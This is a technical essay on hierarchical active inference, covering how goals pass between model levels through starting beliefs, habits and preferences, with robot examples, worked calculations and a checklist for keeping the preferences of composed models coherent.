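A hierarchical model divides a task between levels that work at different speeds. Upper levels represent things that change slowly, such as which room a robot is in, and lower levels represent things that change quickly, such as its exact position. This makes planning easier, because the upper level can compare a few rooms before the lower level works out any individual moves. The designer has to decide which level the goal belongs to and how that goal should influence the other levels. Torresan and colleagues gave a single-level agent intermediate goals by writing one for every step in advance, whereas a hierarchical agent can choose its intermediate goals as it goes.

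### How the levels communicate

Suppose the robot's building is a row of ten tiles, five in the unheated room and five in the heated room, with a door between the rooms. The upper level has one state for each room and picks the room the robot should be in. The lower level has one state for each tile and moves the robot one tile at a time, taking about ten steps for every step of the upper level.

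The state of the upper level provides context for the lower one. If the upper level assigns high probability to the robot being in the heated room, the lower level starts with most of its probability on the heated tiles. The lower level then adds up its probabilities for the tiles in each room and passes the totals up as an observation. This observation is a probability distribution, so the choice between Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules comes up again.

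Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2017), in *Deep temporal models and active inference*, compare the levels to the hands of a clock, where the second hand completes a circle for every tick of the minute hand. In their simulations, the upper level waits for the lower level to finish a sequence, updates its beliefs and then gives the lower level new starting beliefs. They say the levels could also update at the same time, but waiting is simpler because one routine can then solve every level. Tull and colleagues show that an agent can minimise the variational free energy of a whole model by minimising it within each component. Since variational free energy doesn't involve the prior preferences, C, this result doesn't show whether the levels' goals agree.

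In the 2017 scheme, the levels exchange only beliefs about states. The upper level therefore receives information about where the robot ended up, but not about how badly it did by the lower level's preferences or whether its goal was impossible.

There are three basic ways to pass a goal down, and real systems often combine them:

| | What the upper level sends | How often | What the lower level does if it can't reach the goal |
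|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs or habits | D or E for the lower level | Once per upper-level step | Corrects the belief from its observations, or keeps following the habit |
| Selected preferences | C for the lower level | Once per upper-level step, or when the lower level finishes | Gets as close as C encourages it to, and may keep trying |
| Fixed preferences at every level | Context but no goal | The context changes with each upper-level step, but C never does | Carries on pursuing its own preferences |

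### Starting beliefs and habits

Suppose the robot is in the unheated room, the upper level picks the heated one, and its model gives such a move a 95% chance of success. It then gives the lower level a starting belief of 0.95 for the heated tiles. If someone has locked the door, the robot stays in the unheated room. Its first cold reading lowers the probability of the heated room only to 73%, and a second cold reading lowers it to 28%. With an even starting belief, one cold reading lowered it to 12.5%, so the goal has again distorted the robot's belief about where it is.

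Starting beliefs work better when the upper level's moves almost never fail, as in the reading task that Friston and colleagues simulate. Each "word" is a square with pictures in some of its four quadrants. A bird next to a cat means "flee", a bird next to seeds means "feed", and a bird diagonally across from seeds means "wait". The upper level keeps track of which of six four-word sentences it is reading. It can go on to the next word, which always works, or stop and declare the sentence happy or sad. The lower level moves the eyes between the quadrants of the current word.

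The upper level's only preference is to avoid being wrong, which C makes about 54 times less likely than being right or undecided. The lower level has no preferences. It looks around the word until its uncertainty falls to 1/64 of a nat, and then the upper level takes over. In the trial the researchers describe in detail, the reader needed one or two eye movements per word and correctly declared the story happy. It was also confident that a bird was in a quadrant of the first word where it had never looked, because it had seen a cat, which appears only in "flee".

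When the upper level moves to a new word, it sends the lower level a new D, with probabilities for the words it predicts there. The lower level's task is always to reduce uncertainty, and the upper level directs it only by choosing what it looks at. Friston and colleagues say preferences are usually restricted to the highest levels of a hierarchy. This rules out conflict between the levels' preferences, although their beliefs can still disagree. For example, when the researchers made the true sentence eight times less probable in advance, the reader's beliefs took longer to settle.

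This design would suit a robot that has to find out which room contains a parcel. But if the lower level has no preferences, nothing at that level would lead the robot to carry the parcel anywhere. The notation in *Deep temporal models and active inference* does allow the lower level to have preferences set from above, since both D and C depend on the state of the level above. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* puts the same two dependencies into one formula. The reading simulation just doesn't use C's dependence on the level above to give the lower level a goal.

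The upper level can also send a habit. If it sets E to 0.9 for moving right, the lower level moves right 90% of the time even with no preferences of its own. At a locked door, the lower level keeps choosing to move right at the same rate, because E doesn't depend on the result.

#### Learning a habit for each doorway

Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, describe an agent that learns both the rooms and the habits for moving between them. It first explores at random and learns a successor matrix M. Each entry M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent expects if it starts from s, with later visits counting for less. If T contains the transition probabilities under random movement and γ is the discount factor, then

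M = (I − γT)⁻¹

The agent then groups its states into "macro states", using M to measure how similar two states are. In a building, these groups tend to match the rooms, because a randomly moving agent usually stays in a room for a while before leaving. For each pair of neighbouring rooms, the agent picks a "bottleneck" tile just across the boundary and stores the best move towards it from every tile in the first room.

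To reach a goal, the upper level picks the best neighbouring room and the lower level follows the stored moves. The upper level sends only the identity of a stored policy, once for each room the agent crosses. The stored policy is in effect a habit, although the agent originally found it by planning. Once the agent is in the goal's room, the lower level plans the remaining moves using its own preferences.

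The two levels' preferences are connected, because the upper level computes the score of each room from the scores of its tiles:

G(S) = Σ G(s), for every tile s in room S

It then uses a successor matrix for rooms to find the neighbour with the best long-run score. The paper treats these scores as rewards, so here higher is better. When the goal moves, the agent recomputes the preferences at both levels and keeps everything else it has learned.

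Adding up the tiles' values doesn't guarantee that the levels agree. In the maze experiments, the goal is worth 100 and every other tile −1. A room of 200 tiles that contains the goal would score −99, while an empty room of 50 tiles would score −50. The upper level could then send the robot away from the goal because the room containing it is too big. In the reported mazes, the groups contain only about 50 to 60 tiles on average, so a typical room with the goal keeps a positive score. Averaging the values instead of summing them would prevent this particular mistake.

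Rangarajan and Rao compare their hierarchical agent with a flat one that uses the successor matrix only at the lower level. On a 9 × 9 grid with a winding path, the hierarchical agent reached the goal consistently after about 750 training episodes, while the flat agent was still failing after several thousand. The hierarchical agent also solved a task that required fetching a key before going to the goal. In a third task, it took a longer route to avoid a room with very noisy observations, because the ambiguity of the tiles there worsened the room's score.

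The researchers then tried mountain car and three mazes with continuous movement, which they divided into small cells:

| | Upper-level decisions, hierarchical agent | Steps, flat agent | Goals reached, hierarchical agent | Goals reached, flat agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 8 | 105 | Not tested | Not tested |
| U-shaped maze | 4 | 135 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium maze | 5 | 839 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
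| Large maze | 6 | Failed within 20,000 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The first two columns come from tests with a single goal and overstate the difference, because they count the hierarchical agent's decisions about rooms but the flat agent's individual steps. In the U-shaped maze, the trained hierarchical agent still took about 150 steps to reach the goal, so its route was no shorter. The number of goals reached is better evidence. Rangarajan and Rao explain the flat agent's failures by the discount factor of 0.95, which multiplies the value of a goal 150 cells away by about 0.0005, so the values of different directions hardly differ. With a discount factor of 0.99 the multiplier would be 0.22, so the flat agent might have done considerably better with a different setting.

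The researchers chose the number of macro states by hand, using 4, 8 and 12 for the three mazes. They note that a hierarchical plan may not be optimal in terms of individual moves. The method also depends on well-formed groups. When 80% of the observations in the winding grid were wrong, the groups broke into separate pieces, and the agent got stuck near walls or went round in circles where two groups met. A stored policy can't help here because it contains only one move for each tile.

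### Selected preferences

If the upper level sends a preference, the lower level can plan its own way to satisfy it. If it can't satisfy it, its behavior depends on the shape of the preference. Suppose the upper level sends a hard goal, with 0.91 on the first heated tile and 0.01 on each of the others, and the lower level represents the door as locked. Every tile the robot can reach then has a risk of 4.6 per step, so C doesn't favor any of them. A soft goal that divides the probability by e for each tile of distance gives a risk of 1.8 next to the door and 5.8 at the far end of the room, so the robot waits by the door.

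In both cases, the upper level receives only the information that the robot is still in the unheated room. If the upper level's model cannot represent a locked door, it will probably send the same goal again.

In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026), the model passes one preferred location at a time from its upper level to its lower level. The task is based on an experiment in which rodents had to visit four places in a maze in a repeating order, A, B, C, D, to collect rewards. The places changed between blocks of trials, but the cycle stayed the same. The upper level learns the cycle, and its only action is to advance to the next goal. A separate table, the "grounding likelihood", gives the probability that each of the maze's 105 locations is the current A, B, C or D. The agent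 draws a location from this table, and the lower level prefers states closer to it.

The cycle that one version of the agent learned from the first block also worked in the other 39. A comparison agent without a reusable cycle trained on all 40 blocks in advance and got similar average results, but it failed to settle on a solution in three of them. This is good evidence for separating the order of the goals from their locations, at least when every task has the same order. The agent has only one cycle, and the researchers leave competition between several cycles to later work.

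The lower level keeps its goal until it arrives there or finds a reward. In the maze it can always arrive, but the heated-room robot could do neither behind its locked door, so it would be stuck. The agent copes better when it reaches a goal and finds no reward, because each such visit slightly weakens the link between the goal and that location by strengthening the links to all the others. But with 105 locations, it would take about 2,000 unrewarded visits to a location that had produced one reward before the other links were as strong. The basic agent avoids this delay by starting each block with a new table. Another version keeps several tables and adds one when none of them fits its recent observations.

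*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) uses selected preferences in a simulated household robot. The top level decides where to go and what to pick up or put down. The "actions at one level become the preferences of the level below", down to the controller that moves the wheels and arm. The robot tidied objects, unpacked groceries and set a table, and it outperformed the best earlier methods on all three tasks.

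In this robot, a retry model between the top level and the controller keeps a list of directions from which to approach an object. If the robot fails to pick the object up, the retry model selects another direction and sends the controller a new goal. The top level can keep its goal while the robot tries different ways to achieve it. But the designers had to anticipate which skills would fail and provide the alternatives, and a list of approach directions doesn't help if the object is behind a locked door.

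#### Sending uncertain preferences

The goal may be uncertain at the upper level. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, study this with a simulated arm that has to touch two of four objects at once. Only a simulated user is told which two. One component shows the user a possible movement, receives a yes-or-no response and updates its beliefs about the six possible pairs. It then sends the arm's controller the probability that each object is a target, and the controller uses these probabilities to weight its preferences for touching the objects. The components aren't levels of a single generative model, but communicating a goal between them poses the same problem.

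They exchange these numbers twice in every cycle, before and after the user responds, so the controller's preferences can change with each response. Paterson and colleagues tested arms with three to six links, with 144 episodes for each. The arm could do the task this way, but it succeeded less often than when the controller received the true targets directly. The simulated user responded exactly as the component's model expected, which a real person would not do.

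Four separate probabilities leave out some of the information in the first component's beliefs. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to the pair of objects 1 and 2, and 0.5 to the pair 3 and 4. Each object then has a probability of 0.5. The component would send the same four numbers if it gave all six pairs equal probability. Touching objects 1 and 3 would therefore satisfy the controller's preferences as well as touching objects 1 and 2, although the first component has ruled out the pair 1 and 3. Sending a probability for each pair would avoid this, but the controller would need preferences over pairs to use them.

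### Fixed preferences at every level

A designer can also give each level preferences that never change. Some of these are useful at the bottom of a hierarchy. For example, the controller in Pezzato and colleagues' household robot avoids collisions while it pursues the goals it receives. But a fixed preference can conflict with a goal from a higher level.

Suppose a parcel is in the unheated room, so the upper level prefers to be there. The lower level still gives warm readings a preference of 0.8. The robot is at the door and has to enter one of the rooms. A step in the heated room has an expected free energy of 0.36, and a step in the unheated room has 1.19. With equal habits, the lower level chooses the heated room 70% of the time. To make the robot more likely to fetch the parcel than not, the upper level would also have to send the lower level a habit of more than 70% for the unheated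 room.

That figure is for a single step. If the robot has to spend ten steps in whichever room it enters, the differences add up, and the habit has to favour the unheated room by more than 4,000 to 1. A level that works faster can therefore gain influence by scoring more steps. Strengthening its preferences has a similar effect. With a preference of 0.99 for warm readings, the habit has to give the unheated room a probability of 94% even for a single step. A designer who adjusts only the lower level could therefore stop the robot from fetching parcels.

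Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, discuss this kind of conflict using the main example of a restaurant customer who is on a diet but wants cake. They propose that the brain has two parallel hierarchies, one for control and one for motivation. Each level of the control hierarchy sends starting states and preferences to the level below. The motivational hierarchy computes how important each goal currently is and sets the precision of those preferences accordingly. Bodily needs such as hunger enter at the lower levels of the motivational hierarchy, so goals can come from below as well as from above.

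In the restaurant, the customer's brain might infer that the diet matters more than the cake. It then lowers the precision of preferences about taste and raises the precision of preferences for signs of keeping to the diet, such as having chosen the healthy option. On the customer's birthday, it may do the opposite. Pezzulo and colleagues apply the same idea to conflicts within a level, such as between hunger and thirst.

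The robot's upper level could treat the preference for warmth in the same way. Halving its precision lowers the preference for warm readings from 0.8 to 0.67. For a stay of ten steps, the habit needed to fetch the parcel falls from about 4,000:1 to 64:1. This weakens the conflict without making the preferences agree, which would require them all to be marginals of one joint distribution. The upper level must also restore the precision at the right time, or the robot will stay in the cold after it has collected the parcel.

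In this theory, this control can also break down if the lower levels become too precise, for instance through overtraining, and stop responding to the levels above. The agent then repeats an old behaviour even when its result is no longer worth having, which Pezzulo and colleagues connect with habits and compulsions. Progress towards a goal can also make the goal harder to abandon, because it increases the agent's confidence in its current policy. They list as an open question how the brain avoids pursuing unattainable goals or giving up too early.

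Pezzulo and colleagues ran one simulation, a waiting game in which the agent can accept a low offer or wait for a better one and risk losing the first. In one run it waited and accepted a high offer at the tenth choice, and in another it lost the low offer at the fifth. Its confidence in its policies changed differently in the two runs, depending on whether it could still get what it preferred. But the game has only one level, and they acknowledge that it isn't explicitly hierarchical. It therefore doesn't test whether one level can find the right precision for another, and in the parcel example the designer would still have to choose that number by hand.

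## Checking whether preferences stay coherent when models are composed

Both levels of the parcel robot worked as designed, and they conflicted only because they had to share one body. A designer who assembles an agent from ready-made components would like to check for such conflicts before running it. Tull and colleagues prove two theorems about free energy in composed models. The theorems cover beliefs, not preferences, but they show what a check on preferences has to include.

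### What adds up for beliefs

An open model M takes an input i and produces hidden states s and observations o. If q is the agent's belief about the input and the hidden states, the model's variational free energy (VFE) is

F(q; o) = E_q[−ln M(s, o|i)] − H[q]

For a model without an input, this is the ordinary VFE. Theorem 45 covers two models in sequence, where the output wire of the upper model is the input wire of the lower one. If the agent holds independent beliefs q₁ and q₂ about the two models' variables, then

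F(q₁ ⊗ q₂; o) = F₁(q₁; o₁) + F₂(q₂; o)

The symbol ⊗ marks the independence. The lower model receives the real observation o, and the upper model receives o₁, which is whatever q₂ implies about the shared wire. The lower model's beliefs about its input therefore serve as the upper model's observation. Theorem 46 shows that when two models are side by side, each with its own observation, their VFEs add. Both proofs use the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

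Tull and colleagues conclude that an agent can minimise its overall VFE by minimising it within each component. Parallel models with unconnected inputs can do this independently, but models in sequence have to take each other into account. Suppose the upper model gives the heated room a probability of 0.9, and the lower model, the robot's sensor, reads cold. The table compares the results of minimising only the lower model's VFE and minimising the total.

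| | Minimising the lower VFE only | Minimising the total |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the heated room | 12.5% | 56% |
| Upper model's VFE | 2.03 | 1.07 |
| Lower model's VFE | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Total | 2.25 | 1.83 |

The lower model's VFE contains no prior over its input, so minimising it alone amounts to assuming both rooms were equally likely beforehand. The best overall belief gives the lower model a considerably higher VFE. Theorem 45 therefore gives the designer a way to add up the parts, but the agent still has to minimise the sum.

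The independence assumption can also make beliefs less accurate. Suppose an upper model has a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down, and a shared wire that always carries the switch's position. The lower model produces the same observation either way. The correct belief is that both positions are equally likely and that the switch and the wire agree, but independent beliefs can't represent this agreement. If they leave any uncertainty, they give some probability to a mismatch, which the model rules out, and the VFE becomes infinite. The best independent beliefs are therefore certain of one position, even though nothing favors it. Their VFE is 0.69, compared with zero for the correct belief.

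One remedy is to let each component keep a joint belief over all its variables, including the shared one, and to require the components to agree about that variable. Its entropy would then count twice. The Bethe approximation, which *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) uses for planning models, subtracts the extra copy:

H ≈ H[q₁] + H[q₂] − H[q_shared]

If the connections in the model form no loops, this is exact, and it gives the correct VFE of zero in the switch example.

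St Clere Smithe and Perin (2025), in *AutoBayes*, instead let the upper model's beliefs depend on the value of the shared wire. Their chain rule for free energy is

F(π; o) = E_y[F_upper(π; y)] + F_lower(π′; o)

Here π is the prior over the upper model's input, and π′ is the upper model's resulting prediction for the shared wire, which becomes the lower model's prior. The value y comes from the lower model's posterior. Information therefore travels both ways, and the paper compares this to backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing errors back through their layers.

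St Clere Smithe and Perin point out a limit to this comparison. Changing the upper model's parameters alters π′ and so affects the lower VFE, and changing the lower model's parameters alters y and so affects the upper VFE. If each part computes a gradient from its own VFE, the gradients omit these cross-effects. St Clere Smithe and Perin call the resulting composition "lax" and expect software to correct for it, but leave that software for later work.

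Composing models in parallel causes a similar loss. The combined posterior uses only the separate marginals of a joint prior, so it ignores any correlation between the two inputs. For ordinary entropies, the size of this loss is the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The same quantity appears when preferences are included.

### Preferences fall outside the theorems

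Preferences enter only through the expected free energy (EFE). Tull and colleagues define the EFE for a single model and prove no theorem about how it composes. Their definition also makes the question hard to pose, because preferences apply only to observations, and when two models join in sequence, the upper model's output becomes a hidden state of the combined model. The combined EFE therefore has no place for a preference that the designer attached to that output. The designer can keep the preference by keeping a copy of the shared wire as an output, which St Clere Smithe and Perin's framework allows through an operation called "reveal".

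No later work seems to supply the missing theorem. The closest results split the EFE of one model into local pieces. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2025) shows that when a model's dynamics, beliefs and preferences all factorise over time steps, the preferences and epistemic priors reduce to separate terms for each step. The agent can then plan by passing messages between neighbouring parts of the model, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of parts instead of exponentially. In the paper's version of DoorKey, the agent plans 22 steps ahead with about 5⁴⁹ possible observations, too many to list. But because the epistemic priors depend on the agent's beliefs, the agent has to alternate between updating the two, with no guarantee of convergence.

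According to *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025), some of these terms are entropies of combinations such as the previous state and the current action, and no single factor or wire in the model carries a belief about exactly that combination. The paper adds beliefs about these combinations, but the computing resources required then grow with the square of the number of states. It suggests partitioning the states into a hierarchy to solve this, but doesn't attempt it. The 2026 paper by Nuijten and colleagues removes the circular definition by attaching each correction to a single factor and turning the troublesome conditional distributions into free variables.

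All of these results start from one set of preferences for a complete model and divide up the calculation. But a designer who joins two components has two sets of preferences and must check whether they are compatible. We therefore have to derive directly how joining the components changes the EFE, using the invented examples below.

### Models side by side

Suppose each component has its own hidden states, sensors and preferences, and the combined preference distribution is the product C₁(o₁)C₂(o₂). Ambiguity adds up because each sensor depends only on its own component's states. Expected log preference adds up because the logarithm of the product splits in two. The epistemic value doesn't add up if the predicted outcomes are correlated, since part of what the agent learns from one outcome is then what it would have learned from the other. The sum counts this shared information twice, so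 the correct total is

G = G₁ + G₂ + I(o₁; o₂)

where I is the mutual information between the outcomes. If the agent predicts the outcomes independently, I is zero and the EFE adds up just as VFE does.

If the outcomes are correlated, each part can match its preferences exactly while the whole does not. For example, a robot uses two arms to carry a tray. Each arm can be high or low, and the designer has no preference between the two heights, so each arm's C is (0.5, 0.5). Under one policy, the robot picks a height at random and moves both arms to it. Under the other, it picks each arm's height separately at random. The robot observes the heights perfectly, so G equals the risk.

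| | Arms move together | Arms move independently |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for each arm alone | 0 | 0 |
| Risk for both, product of preferences | 0.69 | 0 |
| Risk for both, joint preference for a level tray | 0.02 | 1.27 |

In the second row, the correlated policy scores ln 2 = 0.69, even though each arm matches its own preferences exactly. A designer who cares about the tray would want the opposite ranking. The third row uses a joint preference that gives 0.49 to each of the two level positions and 0.01 to each of the tilted ones. Each arm's marginal is still (0.5, 0.5), so inspecting each arm's preferences separately cannot show which of the two goals the robot has.

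For a joint preference with marginals C₁ and C₂, the general formula is

G = G₁ + G₂ + I(o₁; o₂) − E_Q[ln (C(o₁, o₂) / C₁(o₁)C₂(o₂))]

The last term rewards the agent for correlations that the preferences also contain. Multiplying separate preferences together leaves those correlations out, so it penalises coordination. This is harmless for unrelated components but usually wrong for parts of one body.

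Correlations also affect exact planning, but differently. Suppose the arms move together and the designer adds a preference of 0.8 for the left arm to be high, with none for the right arm. Updating the predicted heights by Pearl's rule then gives both arms a 0.8 probability of being high. *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* (2017) uses the term "crossover influence" for this effect, where a change to one of two correlated variables changes the distribution of the other. The result is correct, but a designer who looked only at the right arm's component would find nothing there to explain the change.

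The same problem arises between time steps. Standard planning adds up a separate EFE for each step and, as Champion and colleagues note, treats the agent's beliefs about different steps as independent. If a coin flip sends an agent to one of two rooms for ten steps, and C gives each room 0.5 at every step, the risk is zero at each step and in total. If the agent instead compares whole sequences with the product of its preferences, the risk is 9 ln 2 ≈ 6.24, because the first step determines the other nine. The theorem in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* uses risk over whole sequences, so an agent that plans this way can rank policies differently from one that adds up separate steps.

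### Models in sequence

When one model feeds another, the channel between them fixes what the lower level will see if the upper level gets what it prefers. Let A be that channel, C_up the preferences over its input and C_low those over its output. The two are coherent if

C_low = A C_up

This is the single-model likelihood constraint applied between levels. If it holds, both preferences are marginals of the joint distribution A(o|x) C_up(x), and the agent can satisfy both at once.

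Take a channel with columns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and an upper preference of (0.9, 0.1). The lower preference has to be

0.9 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.83, 0.17)

If a designer instead gives the lower level a preference of (0.2, 0.8), an agent that matches its upper preference exactly will have a risk of 0.92 nats at the lower level. This lower preference would pass a check on its own, since it is a column of A. It is the distribution at the lower level when the upper level is certain to be in the second state, to which the upper preference gives low probability. Two preferences can therefore be acceptable individually and still conflict. An agent that minimises the sum of the two risks will be in the first state 67% of the time, with a total risk of 0.71 nats, and will match neither preference.

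The divergence also measures the conflict in the parcel robot. Suppose its upper level prefers the unheated room with a probability of 0.9. The coherent lower preference for a warm reading is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. The lower level's actual preference is 0.8, which gives a divergence of 0.46 nats. Halving its precision reduces the divergence to 0.20 nats. To remove the conflict, the designer would have to replace the preference for warmth with a mild preference for cold.

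A flat preference at one level still affects the risk and can conflict with preferences at other levels. In the first example, a lower-level preference of (0.5, 0.5) is 0.24 nats from the coherent one, so it is better to leave a level without a goal out of the risk.

#### Deeper hierarchies

Each additional noisy channel makes the condition stricter. With the channel above, the lower preference for the first outcome can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. If a second identical channel follows, its input must lie in that range, so the bottom-level preference must lie between 0.34 and 0.83.

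The range narrows by a factor of 0.7 with each level. After five levels it runs only from 0.55 to 0.72, however extreme the preference at the top. In a deep hierarchy of noisy channels, preferences over the bottom observations therefore carry little information about the top-level goal, and a designer who sets a hard goal over those observations will almost certainly create a conflict.

These calculations treat the channel as fixed, but a lower level that acts can change it. When the robot's upper level prefers the heated room, the lower level's policy determines how often the robot gets there. Each policy therefore has its own channel, and the preferences are coherent if at least one of these channels turns C_up into C_low. If the door is locked, there may be no such policy.

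#### Deriving the lower goal from the upper one

The safest way to meet the condition is to compute the lower preferences from the upper ones. Van de Maele and colleagues nearly do this. Their agent uses the same grounding likelihood to connect the two levels of its model and to turn upper-level goals into maze locations. But the lower level receives a single location instead of the full distribution A C_up.

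Even coherent preferences can distort a plan if the agent adds up the risks at both levels. Suppose the preferences are (0.9, 0.1) at the upper level and (0.83, 0.17) at the lower, and a policy is certain to lead to the second upper state. The upper risk is 2.30 and the lower risk is 0.95, for a total of 3.26. But the lower preference follows from the upper one and adds no new information, so the divergence between the predicted and preferred joint distributions is only 2.30. Adding the risks gives the goal about 1.4 times its proper weight, as if the designer had raised its precision.

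The designer can avoid this by writing the lower preferences as conditional on the upper outcome, C(o|x). The two levels then form one joint preference, C_up(x) C(o|x), and the risk does add up:

KL[Q(x, o) ‖ C(x, o)] = KL[Q(x) ‖ C_up(x)] + E_Q(x)[KL[Q(o|x) ‖ C(o|x)]]

This is the nearest thing to a version of Theorem 45 for preferences, and it holds only while the agent keeps track of x. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), St Clere Smithe's doctoral thesis, makes the same point about relative entropy (KL divergence) in general. The chain rule holds only if the composed model keeps the intermediate variable instead of summing it out.

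The last term is the lower level's expected risk, averaged over the contexts that the upper level predicts. The upper level needs this number to choose a context well, but the levels in Friston, Rosch and colleagues' scheme don't exchange it.

### When separate contexts lose their scale

Conditional preferences bring a problem of their own. Suppose a robot can work on either of two floors. On the first floor its two possible outcomes have rewards of 10 and 9, and on the second they have rewards of 1 and 0. With a preference precision λ of 1, normalising each floor's rewards separately gives

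(10, 9) → (0.73, 0.27)

(1, 0) → (0.73, 0.27)

An upper level that receives only these preferences cannot rank the two floors, even though the worst outcome on the first floor has nine times the reward of the best outcome on the second. The missing information is in ln Z, which is 10.31 for the first floor and 1.31 for the second. Adding each floor's ln Z to its log preferences recovers the original rewards.

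*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates the same loss for an operator who decides whether to keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage. It converts the rewards into choice probabilities, normalised separately for each mileage, and then tries to recover the rewards from those probabilities. The reward for keeping a low-mileage engine is 1.00, but it is recovered as 0.24. Every low-mileage reward comes out 0.76 too low and every high-mileage reward 0.10 too high, so the recovered rewards give the correct difference between keeping and replacing at a given mileage but not the correct differences between mileages.

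For the robot, the designer can normalise once over all four combinations of floor and outcome, which gives the first floor a total probability of 0.9999. The joint distribution keeps the scale in the upper level's preferences, where each floor's probability is proportional to its Z. If the designer instead sets the floor probabilities to (0.5, 0.5) by hand, the difference of nine units of reward is lost.

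Z can rank a worse context above a better one because it is a sum over outcomes. At λ = 1, a floor with 100 different outcomes all worth 0 has a Z of 100, while a floor with a single outcome worth 4 has a Z of about 55, so the upper level would rank the first floor higher. At λ = 2, the second floor's Z is about 2,981, and it correctly ranks higher. The designer could also pass the upper level the best expected reward available on each floor, which doesn't depend on how finely the model divides the outcomes.

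### Preferences as effects

Tull and colleagues mention in their closing discussion that Pearl's rule works with any effect, so an agent's preferences don't have to be a distribution. They present this as a point of disagreement between active inference and reinforcement learning. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) defines Pearl's rule in this general form, for any predicate (its name for an effect) that the agent observes through a channel.

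The choice matters for composition because distributions and effects travel in opposite directions. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), by Bart Jacobs, describes how a channel carries distributions forwards, from its inputs to its outputs, and predicates backwards. To carry an effect e back through the channel A, the agent averages its values for each input:

e_up(x) = Σ_o A(o|x) e(o)

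For the original robot, e is (0.8, 0.2) over warm and cold readings. The heated room therefore has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the unheated room has a value of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The upper level can now compare rooms without a model of the sensor. Switching rooms leaves the robot in the heated room with probability 0.875, so the average value is 0.695. The robot got the same figure earlier by predicting its readings and scoring those. *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning* (2018) states the general rule that carrying the distribution forwards or the predicate backwards always gives the same average.

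Reversing the channel with Jeffrey's rule requires a prior over the input, because the rule uses Bayes' theorem. If the robot's prior gives both rooms equal probability, its preference of (0.8, 0.2) over readings becomes a 63% preference for the heated room. If its prior for the heated room is 0.9, the same preference becomes 88%. The upper level's goal would then depend on where the robot believes it is. The reversal also fails to preserve the original preference. With the equal prior, passing the room preference forward through the sensor model gives a warm reading a probability of 0.675 instead of 0.8. Solving C_low = A C_up for C_up needs no prior and gives 83% for the heated room, but the equation may have no solution, as with the robot's preference of 0.99.

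Rewards also propagate backwards by averaging. In the basic step of dynamic programming, a state's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of what follows. *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (2022) describes this step as composing optics, which are pairs of processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process predicts states and the backward process returns values. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) summarises the research that followed, which treats value iteration, Q-learning and other standard algorithms as instances of one construction. Reinforcement learning thus has the kind of rule for composing goals that the EFE lacks. The rule carries back R itself, because carrying back exp(λR) would introduce the optimism of exact planning.

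*Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses exponentiated rewards to build a hierarchy. Its tasks share the same states and dynamics and differ only in the rewards at their boundary states. The agent solves each task separately and obtains a "desirability" for every state. If a new task's exponentiated boundary rewards are a weighted sum of those in the old tasks, its solution is the same weighted sum of the old solutions, so the agent can combine goals it has already learned without having to plan again. This works because desirability obeys a linear equation, which holds only in problems where the agent can set its transition probabilities more or less directly. The weights must also refer to a common scale, so normalising each task's rewards first would make the combined solution wrong.

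#### What each choice costs

Effects need no coherence condition, because an agent can always multiply the effects that arrive at a wire. In the earlier conflict, carrying the lower preference (0.2, 0.8) backwards gives the two upper states values of 0.26 and 0.68. Multiplying these by the upper preference (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.23 and 0.07, so the first state scores higher. If the upper preference were (0.7, 0.3), the products would be 0.18 and 0.20, and the second state would score higher. The calculation always produces an answer, but the sharper preference decides it, and the designer gets no warning that the preferences conflicted.

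An effect can also replace C in the EFE, which subtracts ln Z from every policy's score. The order of policies within a context stays the same, but scores now reflect the difference in scale between contexts. The lowest possible scores on the two floors are −10.31 and −1.31, so the agent prefers the first. However, a score of zero no longer means that predictions match preferences, and the preferences no longer describe how often the designer wants each outcome. A designer who wants a warm reading 80% of the time still needs a distribution, as does anyone who wants to measure how far apart two levels are.

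For most hierarchies, it seems best to use both rewards and a joint distribution. The designer can write the goals as rewards and carry them up to compare contexts, then convert them to a single joint distribution and derive each level's preferences from it. The preferences will agree across levels because they come from the same distribution, and the rewards preserve the scale. But the designer needs access to the whole model at least once, which may not be possible when components come from different suppliers.

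### A checklist for joined models

1. List every preference and the wire it applies to. If the wire becomes internal when the models join, keep a copy of it as an output.
2. For components side by side, look for anything that correlates their outcomes, such as a shared cause or a common policy. If there is something, write a joint preference, or at least add the mutual information to the total EFE.
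3. For each pair of stacked levels, send the upper preference through every channel that the lower level's policies can produce. Compute the smallest divergence from the lower preference. Zero means that the levels are coherent, and anything else is a conflict to resolve or accept deliberately.
4. Repeat this from the top level to the bottom one, because each neighbouring pair may allow preferences that the whole stack rules out.
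5. Where one level's preference follows from another's, count only one of them in the risk. Where a level has no goal, leave it out instead of giving it a flat preference.
6. Use the same λ in every context and normalise over all contexts together. If components arrive with their preferences already normalised, ask for ln Z or the original rewards.
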